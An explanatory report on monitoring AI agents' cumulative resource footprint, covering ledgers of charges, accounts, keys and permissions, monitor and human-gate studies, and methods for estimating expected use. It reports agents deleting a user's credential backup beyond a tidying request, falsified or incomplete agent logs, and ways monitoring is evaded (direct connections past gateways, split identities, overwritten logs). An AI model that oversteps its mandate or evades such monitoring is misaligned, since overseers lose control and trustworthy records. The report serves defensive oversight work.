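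Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 scripted situations in which the next action would break the restriction, and 120 matching harmless ones. The monitor caught 107 of the violations and raised five false alarms. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were evident from the action itself and 69 (86.2%) of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Without the cumulative state, it caught only 16 (20.0%) of those 80.

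The monitor also did worse without other parts of the system. Without the links between files and their sources, it caught 48 of the 80. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A history is therefore of limited use unless the monitor can also check it against what the user allowed.

The monitor also worked as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Two small open models were each tested in 120 runs that contained an attack. With the gate, the number of runs with unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 7 for Qwen3-8B. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When the gate had no cumulative state, unauthorized effects occurred in 31 of the Llama agent's runs instead of 6.

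The drop from 86.2% to 20.0% shows how much this monitor relied on its history, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect elsewhere. The 80 situations are variants of only 16 templates, which Hossain and colleagues wrote to require information from earlier steps. The monitor also had a complete record, and it did worse when parts were missing.

The study mostly covers data flows and permissions. Procurement was one of its three subject areas, but the monitor tracks where data came from and who may receive it, and keeps no running total of charges. Adding up charges should be easier than tracing the sources of a file. Deciding how large a total is reasonable may well be harder, and the study doesn't test that.

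### When the deciding facts are elsewhere

Some violations depend on facts that are not in the agent's record. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder has a harmless name but is restricted to the personnel department and managers. Neither the request nor the file listing shows the restriction.

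Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases of this sort and 60 safe ones, then tested five models on all 120, instructing them to work fast and not ask unnecessary questions. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. Adding the general rules to the instructions cut the overall violation rate in the risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The models still had no information about which files and people the rules applied to.

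A simple checker that searched only visible content, for example for sums of money or words such as "salary", caught 40.1% of the violations. Another checker, which had access to the session history and the hidden facts about files and people, caught 267 of 304 violations (87.8%), with five false alarms. Wu and Gong chose the simple checker to show the limits of reading content alone, and commercial products would probably do better than it.

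Only seven of the 60 risky cases depend mainly on accumulation. In one, the agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and then sends a partner a summary of both. In most of the other cases, spotting the risk depends more on knowing a missing fact than on remembering earlier steps. A footprint monitor also needs such facts, because a ledger may show that an agent took 500 computing credits without showing that they belonged to another team.

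### People as the gate

When a gate refers an action to a person, that person can also lack information about earlier events. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The ordinary prompt briefly described the next action, and the detailed prompt added its exact contents. The full log also gave the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order. The ledger view contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect, without indicating whether that effect broke the rules.

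| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The ledger view, which organized that information, reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment for differences such as subject area and task length. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger view may have had no effect.

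When unsafe actions depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the ledger view and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. The ledger view might work better for money, because a spending total is easier to put in a sentence, but no one in the study had to judge a spending total.

The volunteers were unpaid recruits from social media, and half of the actions they reviewed were unsafe. Someone supervising a real agent may approve hundreds of harmless requests before an unsafe one arrives, and could easily have stopped reading closely by then.

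## Choosing what to count and recording it

A monitor that keeps running totals needs a ledger. Most of what an agent does has no bearing on its footprint, so the ledger needs only the events that change what the agent has used up or what it holds, and those that commit someone to later spending or resource use. These are charges and refunds, the opening and closing of accounts, keys, machines and subscriptions, and jobs that the agent schedules for later. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a scheduled action or a program the agent launched can continue after the agent's own run has ended.

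### What an entry contains

General standards for computer logs supply some of the fields. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces a rule from the US standards agency NIST that every audit record should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, lists seven items for agents, including the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the action it requested, and any later withdrawal of permission.

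Neither list includes an amount, so a log could satisfy both and show that a payment went through without showing whether it was for $6 or $6,000. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticizes a related draft for the same kind of gap, because it doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

Billing formats fill the gap for money. The Joint Development Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), a common format for cloud bills, sorts charges into purchases, usage, taxes, credits and adjustments, and marks corrections. Microsoft's *data dictionary* for billing data has a field for how often a charge occurs, with the values one-time, recurring and usage-based. The value "recurring" identifies a subscription.

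Put together, these sources suggest an entry like the following one, for a purchase on day 9 of the workshop mandate.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event number and time | 31, on day 9 at 14:05 |
| Mandate | Workshop registration site |
| Chain of authority | Organizer, main agent, helper agent |
| Provider and account | Support-chat company, account 7 |
| Event | Subscription started |
| Amount | $60 |
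| Frequency and next charge | Recurring, next due on day 39 |
| Access gained | One key that can read and answer visitors' messages, with no expiry date |
| Source of the record | Card statement, matched to the provider's receipt |

The entry should identify the key without containing the secret. Otherwise, anyone who can read the ledger could use everything the agent holds.

### Money, holdings and permissions

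Money is easy to total across providers because a dollar counts the same at each. Tokens and server-hours can also be summed, as long as each has its own total.

For accounts, keys and machines, the useful figure is the current holding, hⱼ(t). The ledger should also keep the highest number held so far,

hⱼᵐᵃˣ(t) = the largest value of hⱼ(s) for any time s up to t,

so that an agent that started ten servers and shut down nine still has a ten on its record.

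A count of keys doesn't measure how much power they give. One key with full control of an account may matter more than six that can only read, so each key's scope and expiry date should be recorded next to it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate type of record for changes in permission, covering the first grant, later approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry. Anyone who reads these records in order can work out which permissions were in force at any moment.

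Permissions also have to be judged together. Suppose one of the workshop agent's keys can read the registrations, which contain 200 people's names and email addresses, and another can edit the public website. With both keys, the agent can publish those names and addresses, which it couldn't do with either key alone.

Let R(S) be everything an agent can do with a set of permissions S. For any two sets A and B,

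R(A) ∪ R(B) ⊆ R(A ∪ B),

and the right-hand side can be strictly larger. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden ability, may be able to reach it together. The smallest example needs three abilities: u, v, and a forbidden f that requires both u and v. A diagram that only links one ability to another can't represent this case, because neither u nor v leads to f by itself. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves a similar result for skills. If a combination of two skills is safe, then so is each skill, but two safe skills can make an unsafe combination.

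Six keys form 57 combinations of two or more, but a monitor only has to examine the full set each time the agent gains a permission, because the full set allows everything that any smaller combination allows. Knowing what the full set allows is harder. The proofs show that dangerous combinations can exist, but someone still has to write down that reading registrations and editing the website together let the agent publish personal data. Someone also has to decide whether the mandate needs such a combination. The workshop agent needs access to both the registrations and an email service to send confirmations, although the same access would let it send advertising to all 200 people.

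### Commitments, refunds and releases

A total of past charges leaves out money that the agent has already committed. A fuller figure is the projected total,

P = G − R + U + C,

where G is all charges so far, R is refunds received, U is the estimated cost of use that the provider hasn't billed yet, and C is the charges that will fall due before the mandate ends unless someone cancels. If a server costs $2 an hour and has run for 30 hours since the last bill, U is $60. When the real charge arrives, it joins G and the estimate drops out of U.

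A refund should be a new entry that refers to the original charge, which stays in place. In the DN42 case, AWS later reduced its bill. A ledger that replaced the original charge with the reduced one would show the operator's cost correctly, but would erase $4,637.30 in charges from the record of what the agent did.

Credits, which Microsoft describes as vouchers or incentives from the provider, can hide use altogether. Cloudflare offers $100,000 in credits to new startups that incorporate through a Stripe service. An agent working for such a startup could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing while the startup was billed nothing. The billing specification has separate columns for list cost and billed cost, and a footprint ledger should keep both.

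A resource the agent holds should stay in the count until the provider confirms its release, because agents often clean up poorly. In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairs to computer infrastructure, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again but only 38.9% of those on cleanup. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks and concerned leftovers such as a stale incident marker, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents abandon rented servers. Still, it suggests that an agent's report of "task complete" is weak evidence that it has released its resources.

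Deleting the agent doesn't release what it holds either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that an organization that removes an agent's identity must also remove it from every access list and transfer or close whatever the agent owned. Otherwise, the privileges remain and nobody is responsible for them.

### Under whose name

Entries should accumulate under the mandate, whichever agent or session produced them. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna describes agents that return to the same project over days or weeks. Totals therefore have to carry over from one session to the next.

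Purchases by sub-agents are harder to trace. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A delegates a task to agent B, which then calls an outside service. The log contains B's call but not that A started the task, so nobody can trace the call back to the original request. *SARC* (2026) proposes that every log entry record the whole chain, from the person who made the request through each agent, along with the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, and the authority in force at the time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has the surrounding infrastructure maintain such a chain, not the agents. When agents from several organizations work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records consistent.

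A chain is useful only if each name in it belongs to one party. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns about agents that act through a shared account, and about agents that serve several people without recording whom each task was for. It proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier tied to a named person who is accountable for it.

### Where the records should come from

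The log that the agent's own software writes is the most convenient source, but it can't be the only one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, which makes later edits detectable. Dai and colleagues made one agent program falsify its own log as it ran, omitting the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed inspection all 28 times, because nobody had edited the log after the program wrote it.

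Logs can also be incomplete without any interference. The logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out model replies in 19 of 28 runs. For instance, when the model requested several tool calls at once, the software rejected the request and logged neither the request nor the rejection.

Careful reading of an agent's log was much less reliable at detecting alterations than comparing the log with a second record. Of three model readers, the one that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones noticed 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. Dai and colleagues also recorded the agent's activity from outside and compared the two records mechanically. Anything missing from the agent's log was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was an invention or a change. With rules fixed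 in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for payments, though the case for keeping a second record should still apply.

Other parties already keep that second record of an agent's footprint. Payment companies record charges, identity systems record accounts and permissions, and cloud providers record machines and keys. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to log requests as it observes them, "not as reported by the Agent". Banna describes a Stripe page that shows a project's current and past costs across connected providers, of which there are 49. Purchases made outside Stripe would presumably not appear there.

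### How much existing controls check

A ledger built from a gateway, a control that sits between the agent and its tools, can miss some of the agent's actions. To work out how much, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) identified 15 paths in *guardscope* by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tools, direct network connections and programs left running in the background. They then compared eight arrangements, from no control to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

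A plain gateway checks one of the 15 paths. Routing all tool servers through it raises this to three, and the permission system inside the agent's software checks five. Five paths, including background programs and jobs handed to a scheduler, are not checked by any arrangement outside the kernel.

A kernel control could check 13 paths, but in much less detail. It can detect which files a program opens and which network addresses it contacts, but not which tool or session was responsible. For example, it might record a connection to a web host, but not that the agent had just bought a $60 subscription.

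Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 fixed actions, which covered four of the paths. Their results for the other 11 paths come from analysis alone. A gateway combined with the agent software's permission system checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions. ActPlane, a real kernel-level control, missed all seven tool calls but checked every other action except one network action. Based on these results, the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. An action counted as checked if it passed a point where a control could judge it, but the control might still judge wrongly.

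This is a strong reason to start with the provider's bill, which includes a purchase whichever path the agent used to make it. But a free account at an unfamiliar company won't appear on any bill. To find such accounts, the monitor has to check gateway logs, network records and the inbox that receives sign-up messages.

### The workshop ledger on day 10

By day 10, the workshop agent and a helper agent it started have made eight purchases. The page design came from the hosting company, so it needed no new account.

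| Day | Purchase | Charge | Monthly renewal | New accounts | Live keys | Bought by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domain name | $15 | None | 1 | 0 | Main agent |
| 1 | Web hosting | $25 | $25 | 1 | 1 | Main agent |
| 2 | Registration forms | $35 | $35 | 1 | 1 | Main agent |
| 3 | Email service | $30 | $30 | 1 | 1 | Helper |
| 5 | Database | $45 | $45 | 1 | 1 | Main agent |
| 6 | Visitor statistics | $40 | $40 | 1 | 1 | Helper |
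| 8 | Page design | $50 | None | 0 | 0 | Main agent |
| 9 | Support chat | $60 | $60 | 1 | 1 | Helper |
| | **Total** | **$300** | **$235** | **7** | **6** | |

The largest charge is $60, so nothing has reached the $100 gate, and the total is still $100 below the $400 cap. But all six subscriptions renew before the six weeks are over. With no refunds and no unbilled use, the projected total is

P = 300 − 0 + 0 + 235 = $535.

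If each subscription renews 30 days after its first charge, and the agent buys nothing else, the billed total will pass $400 on day 35, when the database renews. The projected total passed $400 on day 8, when the page design raised it from $365 to $415. Counting commitments reveals the overrun 27 days earlier, while the organizer can still cancel something.

The ledger doesn't settle whether a workshop for 200 people needs a database, visitor statistics and support chat.

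### How ledgers fail

*Missing telemetry* means that a system didn't send records it should have. Suppose the workshop ledger takes its charges from a gateway, but the helper buys the support chat over a direct connection. The ledger shows seven charges totalling $240, and nothing in it looks wrong. The gap appears only when someone compares the ledger with the card statement, which shows eight charges totalling $300. Zhao constructs a similar case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway's log lists four. The signature is valid, but it can't rule out an email that the agent's log omitted.

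With *late bills*, the recorded total stays level while costs build up. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that an agent using paid services can exceed its budget in ways that become visible only after it has run up significant cost. The warning sign is a running machine with no recent charge. The Joint Development Foundation's format records how complete the billing data is and when the provider last updated it, and the ledger can show both beside the total. For the workshop, the ledger could show "$240, complete to day 8", since "$240" alone could be mistaken for the total on day 10.

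*Split identities* divide one footprint into several smaller ones. If the ledger kept separate totals for the main agent and the helper, it would show $170 and $130, neither close to $400. Kurady and colleagues point out that keeping more history doesn't help when the ledger groups events under the wrong identities. A payment card or domain name shared by two supposedly separate agents can expose the split. A ledger can also count someone else's actions as the agent's. In Zhao's case, the fourth email came from an account that a person might also have used, so the gateway's log doesn't establish that the agent sent it.

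Combining sources can introduce new errors. If the card statement and the provider's bill give the same $60 purchase different reference numbers, the ledger may count it twice and show $360, which is more than the card's total. Records can also arrive out of order. If a key's revocation arrives before its creation, the count of active keys may briefly fall below zero.

*Deleted evidence* is the hardest failure to repair. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite, and recommends storage that accepts only additions or makes tampering evident. A gap in the event numbers can reveal a deletion, as can a live key on the provider's list whose creation has no log entry. Kurady and colleagues note that no later analysis can recover the evidence if every copy is gone.

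The ledger should then show the gap as unknown, not as zero. In one of Zhao's cases, an hour of a server's log is lost, so no one can tell whether anyone had approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao marks the question undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate fault. If the workshop's email provider stopped returning its list of keys, the correct entry would be "five live keys confirmed, email provider unknown".

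## Estimating what a mandate should need

On day 10, the workshop ledger shows $300 in charges, seven accounts, six live keys and $235 a month in renewals. Whether that is too much depends on the expected footprint for this kind of mandate at this stage. The estimate should list each resource separately and give a range for each, because two sensible agents can do the same job in different ways.

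There are six main ways to get such a range.

| Method | What it needs | When it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the mandate | The person's own words | Before the run |
| Past runs | Records of similar mandates at the same stage | Before the run |
| Advance forecast | A model or formula that reads the task | Before the run |
| Updated forecast | A live record of the run, and past runs to learn from | During the run |
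| Reference run | Another agent and a safe place for it to work | Before the run or alongside it |
| Least sufficient access | A list of what each permission allows, and a way to test the task without it | Before the run |

Most of the evidence is about tokens, with a little about money and permissions and almost none about accounts or subscriptions. Token use is a poor proxy for accounts and subscriptions because it depends heavily on which model does the work, while the number of accounts a registration site needs should depend mainly on the site.

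### Limits in the mandate

A stated limit outranks any statistic because it comes from the person who is paying, but people state few limits. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the best app an agent can build with certain capabilities. The user doesn't mention money, but surely doesn't want unlimited spending. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list off-limits actions either. In one test, a user asked coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of them junk. Three of four agents also deleted an old backup of the user's credentials.

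Implied limits rule out absurd amounts. A six-week mandate, for example, rarely calls for a one-year contract. But nothing in the workshop mandate shows whether a normal site costs $100 or $350.

The wording of a mandate also affects how much an agent uses. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested one model, Kimi K3, on five software repairs, each described in 12 ways. The model attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. Cutting a full specification down to a short statement of what the user needs raised the average cost by 29.7% (90% interval: 5.1% to 58.7%). The increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another, and the model solved the tasks about as often with either version.

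Concrete examples seemed to help the most. Removing the worked examples of correct behaviour increased the number of turns by 7.0%, while removing the general success criteria had no measurable effect. An operator who estimates footprints from detailed mandates will therefore tend to underestimate the footprint of a vague one.

### Past runs of similar tasks

Suppose the operator of the workshop agent has ledgers from 19 earlier mandates for events of about the same size. The table compares these ledgers, which are also invented, with the current run at day 10.

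| | Median of 19 past runs | Highest of 19 past runs | Present run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $110 | $210 | $300 |
| Accounts | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Live keys | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Monthly commitments | $60 | $110 | $235 |

The present run is above all 19 on every line, although it is still $100 under its cap. The gap is widest for monthly commitments, which are almost four times the median. This doesn't prove the purchases were unnecessary, since the workshop may need something the earlier events didn't. How large a gap should raise an alarm is a separate decision.

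The monitor has to compare the agent's total so far with the totals of earlier runs at the same stage. An agent that sets up a website buys most of what it needs in the first few days, so a comparison with final totals would hide an early excess.

A single past run that overreached can set the highest value, but the median is less sensitive to such runs. If the three highest runs all contained overreach, leaving them out would move the median only from the 10th lowest value to the midpoint of the 8th and 9th.

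The main evidence on how much repeated runs differ comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which agents fix bugs in real open-source code. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. On average, though, a model's most expensive run on a task cost only about twice as much as its cheapest.

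Both figures can be correct because 30 is the extreme and 2 is an average over hundreds of tasks. If the ratio were 1.7 on 99 tasks and 30 on one, the average would be about 2.

Smékal's repeated runs support this reading. With the description and effort unchanged, costs had a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs follow a lognormal curve, about two-thirds of runs fall between the central cost divided by 1.34 and the central cost multiplied by 1.34. The most and least expensive of four runs would then usually differ by a little less than a factor of two, and even among thousands of runs the gap would not come close to a factor of 30. The extreme cases are therefore probably a different kind of run, such as one that gets stuck. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy,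 which levelled off at moderate cost.

A run that uses twice as many tokens as the last one is unremarkable if the two are comparable. Human judgement of difficulty is a weak guide to whether they are. Experts estimated how long each SWE-bench task would take a professional, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with token use, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

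Token baselines also have to match the model and its settings. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. In Smékal's study, raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from $0.117 to $0.561.

### Forecasts before the run

The easiest forecast to get is the agent's own. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and then estimate how many tokens the repair would take. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which means the forecast explained about 15% of the variation in token use. All the models tended to underestimate. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

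In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) found a larger shortfall with six models on 93 similar tasks. The median forecast was 2% of the tokens used. Gemini 3 Pro typically forecast 1,801 tokens and used 55,969, while GPT-5.2-pro came much closer, forecasting 2,647 and using 3,970. Part of the gap may arise because the models saw a problem description and the test commands, but the actual runs took place in software that allowed many rounds of testing and revision. Forecasts improved somewhat when Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its past results, including how far it usually underestimated.

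If a monitor used these forecasts as the norm, ordinary runs would look excessive. An operator could scale the forecasts up to correct the average, but because the correlations are so weak, the forecasts would still be inaccurate for individual tasks. Even if an agent could forecast better, it could deliberately forecast high if it wanted to use more resources.

A separate program can make the forecast instead. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical predictor of the same name on recorded runs by six models, from a collection of 11,712 runs on 240 tasks. Before a run starts, it has little advantage over guessing the median of past runs. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the predictor's average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 179,000 for the median, on tasks that used 475,600 tokens on average. An operator with only a list of past totals therefore loses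 some accuracy at the start, but not much.

### Forecasts updated during the run

TokenCast becomes much more useful once the agent is working. The agent's software sends the model the growing history of the run at each call, so the operator pays for early text every time. If one step adds 5,000 tokens to the history and 20 calls follow, that step adds 100,000 tokens to the total for those calls.

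TokenCast describes a stretch of the run, A, by three numbers: its number of calls n_A, the growth in the history g_A, and a remainder b_A. The remainder is the stretch's total cost minus what its calls would have cost if each had only re-read the history as it stood at the start of A. When a stretch B follows A, the remainder for the two together is

b_A + b_B + n_B g_A.

The last term accounts for re-reading A's additions in every call of B. The program predicts these quantities for the rest of the run and updates its predictions after each call, which takes about 33 milliseconds of computing time in total per run.

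Ouyang and colleagues compared the method with the best of four others in 96 combinations of task set, model and forecasting point. They also checked how often the outcome fell inside an interval that should contain it 90% of the time.

| Time of forecast | What it predicts | Average error against the best rival | Outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Whole task | 2.2% higher | 82.0% |
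| Before each call to the model | That call | 1.9% lower | 89.8% |
| During a call | That call | 30.4% lower | 92.8% |
| After each call | Rest of the task | 27.8% lower | 91.2% |

Almost all of the gain comes from updating. The initial intervals are also too narrow, since 18% of outcomes fall outside them instead of 10%. A monitor that relied on these intervals from the first minute would flag nearly twice as many ordinary runs as its builder expected.

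The predictor also needs training examples of the kind of task it will monitor. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its error for the remaining cost was 47% higher than that of the model's own forecast, but 15% lower after training on 20 tasks of that kind.

In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model itself updates the forecast. After each turn, it sees the record so far and either gives a range for the resources it still needs or declares the task impossible. Five models did this in four settings, and in all 20 combinations they guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and gave warnings only in the last 20%.

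One of the four settings was a simulated warehouse with budgets for money, time and storage space. For money, a straight-line extrapolation (the average cost per turn so far multiplied by the planned number of turns) often did as well as the models. The models were usually better than extrapolation at forecasting storage space.

Linear extrapolation would mislead the workshop organizer. Spending $300 in 10 days extrapolates to $1,260 over 42 days, more than double the ledger's projection of $535, which is based on known renewals. Extrapolation suits steady costs, such as a server's hourly charge, but the list of renewals is a better guide for set-up purchases.

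An updated forecast can also show early that a run will probably exceed its cap. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven token budgets. They compared stopping each run when it reached the budget with stopping it as soon as the tokens already used plus the predicted remainder exceeded the budget. Stopping on the forecast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average, while the same share of runs reached their recorded end. It saved 34.6% under the tightest budget and 7.8% under the loosest. The replay didn't measure whether the runs that reached their end had solved the task.

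### Reference runs by another agent

In a reference run, a separate agent works on the same mandate, and the operator compares the two agents' footprints. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated job market for agents, uses this idea to price work. Its "reference cost" is the number of tokens that a baseline model uses on the task with a standard prompt.

One trial run of a task can greatly improve an estimate of its cost. Smékal tried to predict the cost of a new task under different descriptions and effort levels. Predictions based only on the four other tasks had a typical error of 161%. A single trial run, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten trial runs cut it to 25%. To keep the true cost within budget 90% of the time, an operator would still have to set the budget at 1.9 times the estimate after one trial run, or 1.7 times after ten. The trial runs used the same model as the runs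 they predicted, so the study doesn't show how well one model's cost predicts another's.

Repeating a software repair is easy, because the second agent can work on a copy of the code. But an agent that actually repeated the workshop mandate would buy a second domain and open a second set of accounts. To avoid this, the operator would need imitation shops with realistic prices, and would have to guess in advance what an agent might try to buy.

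A reference agent can also share the faults of the monitored agent. If both run on the same model and tend to add paid visitor statistics, the reference run will make that purchase look normal. Using several different models reduces this risk. The operator should also check that each reference agent finished the job, because one that stops early will make the job seem to need fewer resources than it does.

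### The least access that suffices

An operator can aim to grant only the permissions an agent needs to finish its task, which is a stricter standard than granting what past agents usually held. Organizations rarely do this for employees, because nobody has time to reset a person's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

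One way to check such a list is to remove an item and rerun the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the permissions that instruction files request for coding agents. It removes one permission at a time and marks it as unnecessary for that task if the work still passes its tests. *SkillScope* (2026) similarly replays a task without a given action and checks whether the result still meets the user's goal. It separately checks whether the request authorized the action.

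The workshop operator could run a copy of the site without the support-chat key. If people can still register and receive confirmations, the task probably didn't need the chat. But a short test may miss a need that arises in week five. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead when two of them are interchangeable, because each looks unnecessary even though the task fails if both are removed.

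A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, treats a task T as a set of operations and writes A(F) for everything that a set of permissions F allows. F is sufficient if

T ⊆ A(F),

and F is no larger than another set G if A(F) ⊆ A(G). Often neither of two sufficient sets contains the other. To read project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can hold either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations across 10 services and includes the power to change BigQuery data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. Which is the lesser access depends on whether the operator is more worried about altered data or exposed data.

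Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's workplace services, between 29.8% and 33.3% had several smallest sets of permissions, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. These rates describe the tables and may not hold for the tasks people give agents.

Simple privilege levels don't settle such cases. For one Microsoft task, the two candidate sets reach 355 and 11 addresses through which software can act, yet Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level, 4. A monitor can accept any of the smallest sets, or the operator can decide beforehand which kind of risk matters more.

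*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent chooses to do it. For example, an agent that builds the registration form itself needs no account with a forms company. Basing the expected footprint on the agent's own plan is therefore risky. In the DN42 case, that method would have set the expected footprint at five very large servers.

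People can set the standard instead. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) does this for 2,000 artificial tasks. Each task has a reviewed "sufficient-authority envelope", with a score from 0 to 1 on each of six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and lasting changes. For example, if an agent only has to read a bug report and suggest a repair, any change to a file is excessive.

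On each dimension, let z(aₜ) be the score of the agent's action at step t, and r the score that the task requires. The excess is

max(0, maxₜ z(aₜ) − r).

Tu and Tu used this measure to train a small model. In the best of three training attempts, the share of 2,896 test runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On Yang and colleagues' test, in which low-privilege tools fail temporarily, the trained model did no better under the standard instructions.

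This standard has the advantage of not depending on what agents usually do. But it records only the most powerful action, so an agent that opens one unneeded account could get the same score as one that opens 50. A footprint monitor would have to keep counts as well. Tu and Tu also acknowledge that the envelopes encode judgements that may be wrong.

### Evidence about money

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, provide rare evidence on purchases. They gave 12 models budgets of a few cents to buy data for financial questions, using real digital payments. When asked to work out the combined market value of two companies, all 12 models made the same four purchases, for $0.030 in total. The task left almost no choice about what to buy, so a reference run by any one model would have predicted the others' purchases exactly.

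Spending varied more when the question was open-ended. When asked whether a price difference between markets offered a profit after fees, GPT-6 Astra made three purchases for $0.022 and scored 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made eight for $0.060 and ran out of turns before submitting an answer.

A normal total can also hide an improper purchase. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001, bringing its total to $0.013. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and paid another seller $0.010 for the data, bringing its total to $0.022. The run with the duplicate payment cost less. A spending range would have missed the duplicate, but a check for repeated purchases in the ledger would have caught it.

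The published results include only one run per model on each task, so they can't show how much a model's spending varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues also work for the company whose service the models ran through. Their budgets are thousands of times smaller than the workshop's. None of these studies counts the accounts an agent opens, the keys it leaves active or the subscriptions it starts, so an operator who wants a baseline for those will have to collect it.

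### When a forecast learns to expect excess

A monitor needs a norm, which describes what the mandate requires, rather than a forecast, which estimates what the agent will use. A more accurate forecast can be less suitable as a norm because it also predicts any use the mandate doesn't require.

After step k, an updated forecast of the total is

T̂ₖ = Sₖ + R̂ₖ,

where Sₖ is the amount used so far and R̂ₖ is the predicted remainder. At the last step nothing remains, so the forecast equals the actual total, however wasteful the run was. If a monitor raises an alarm only when the agent departs from its latest forecast, an agent that wastes money steadily may never trigger it.

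Before one code repair, TokenCast predicted a total of 194,638 tokens. It raised the forecast to 281,746 when a check failed partway through, and the run finally used 243,371. In another run, the agent kept working on files after it had produced its answer, and the forecast rose to include that work. Both revisions made sense as forecasts, but the extra file work may be what a monitor should question. The number of calls without progress is one of the most important inputs to the updated forecast, so TokenCast can forecast high use for an agent that is stuck.

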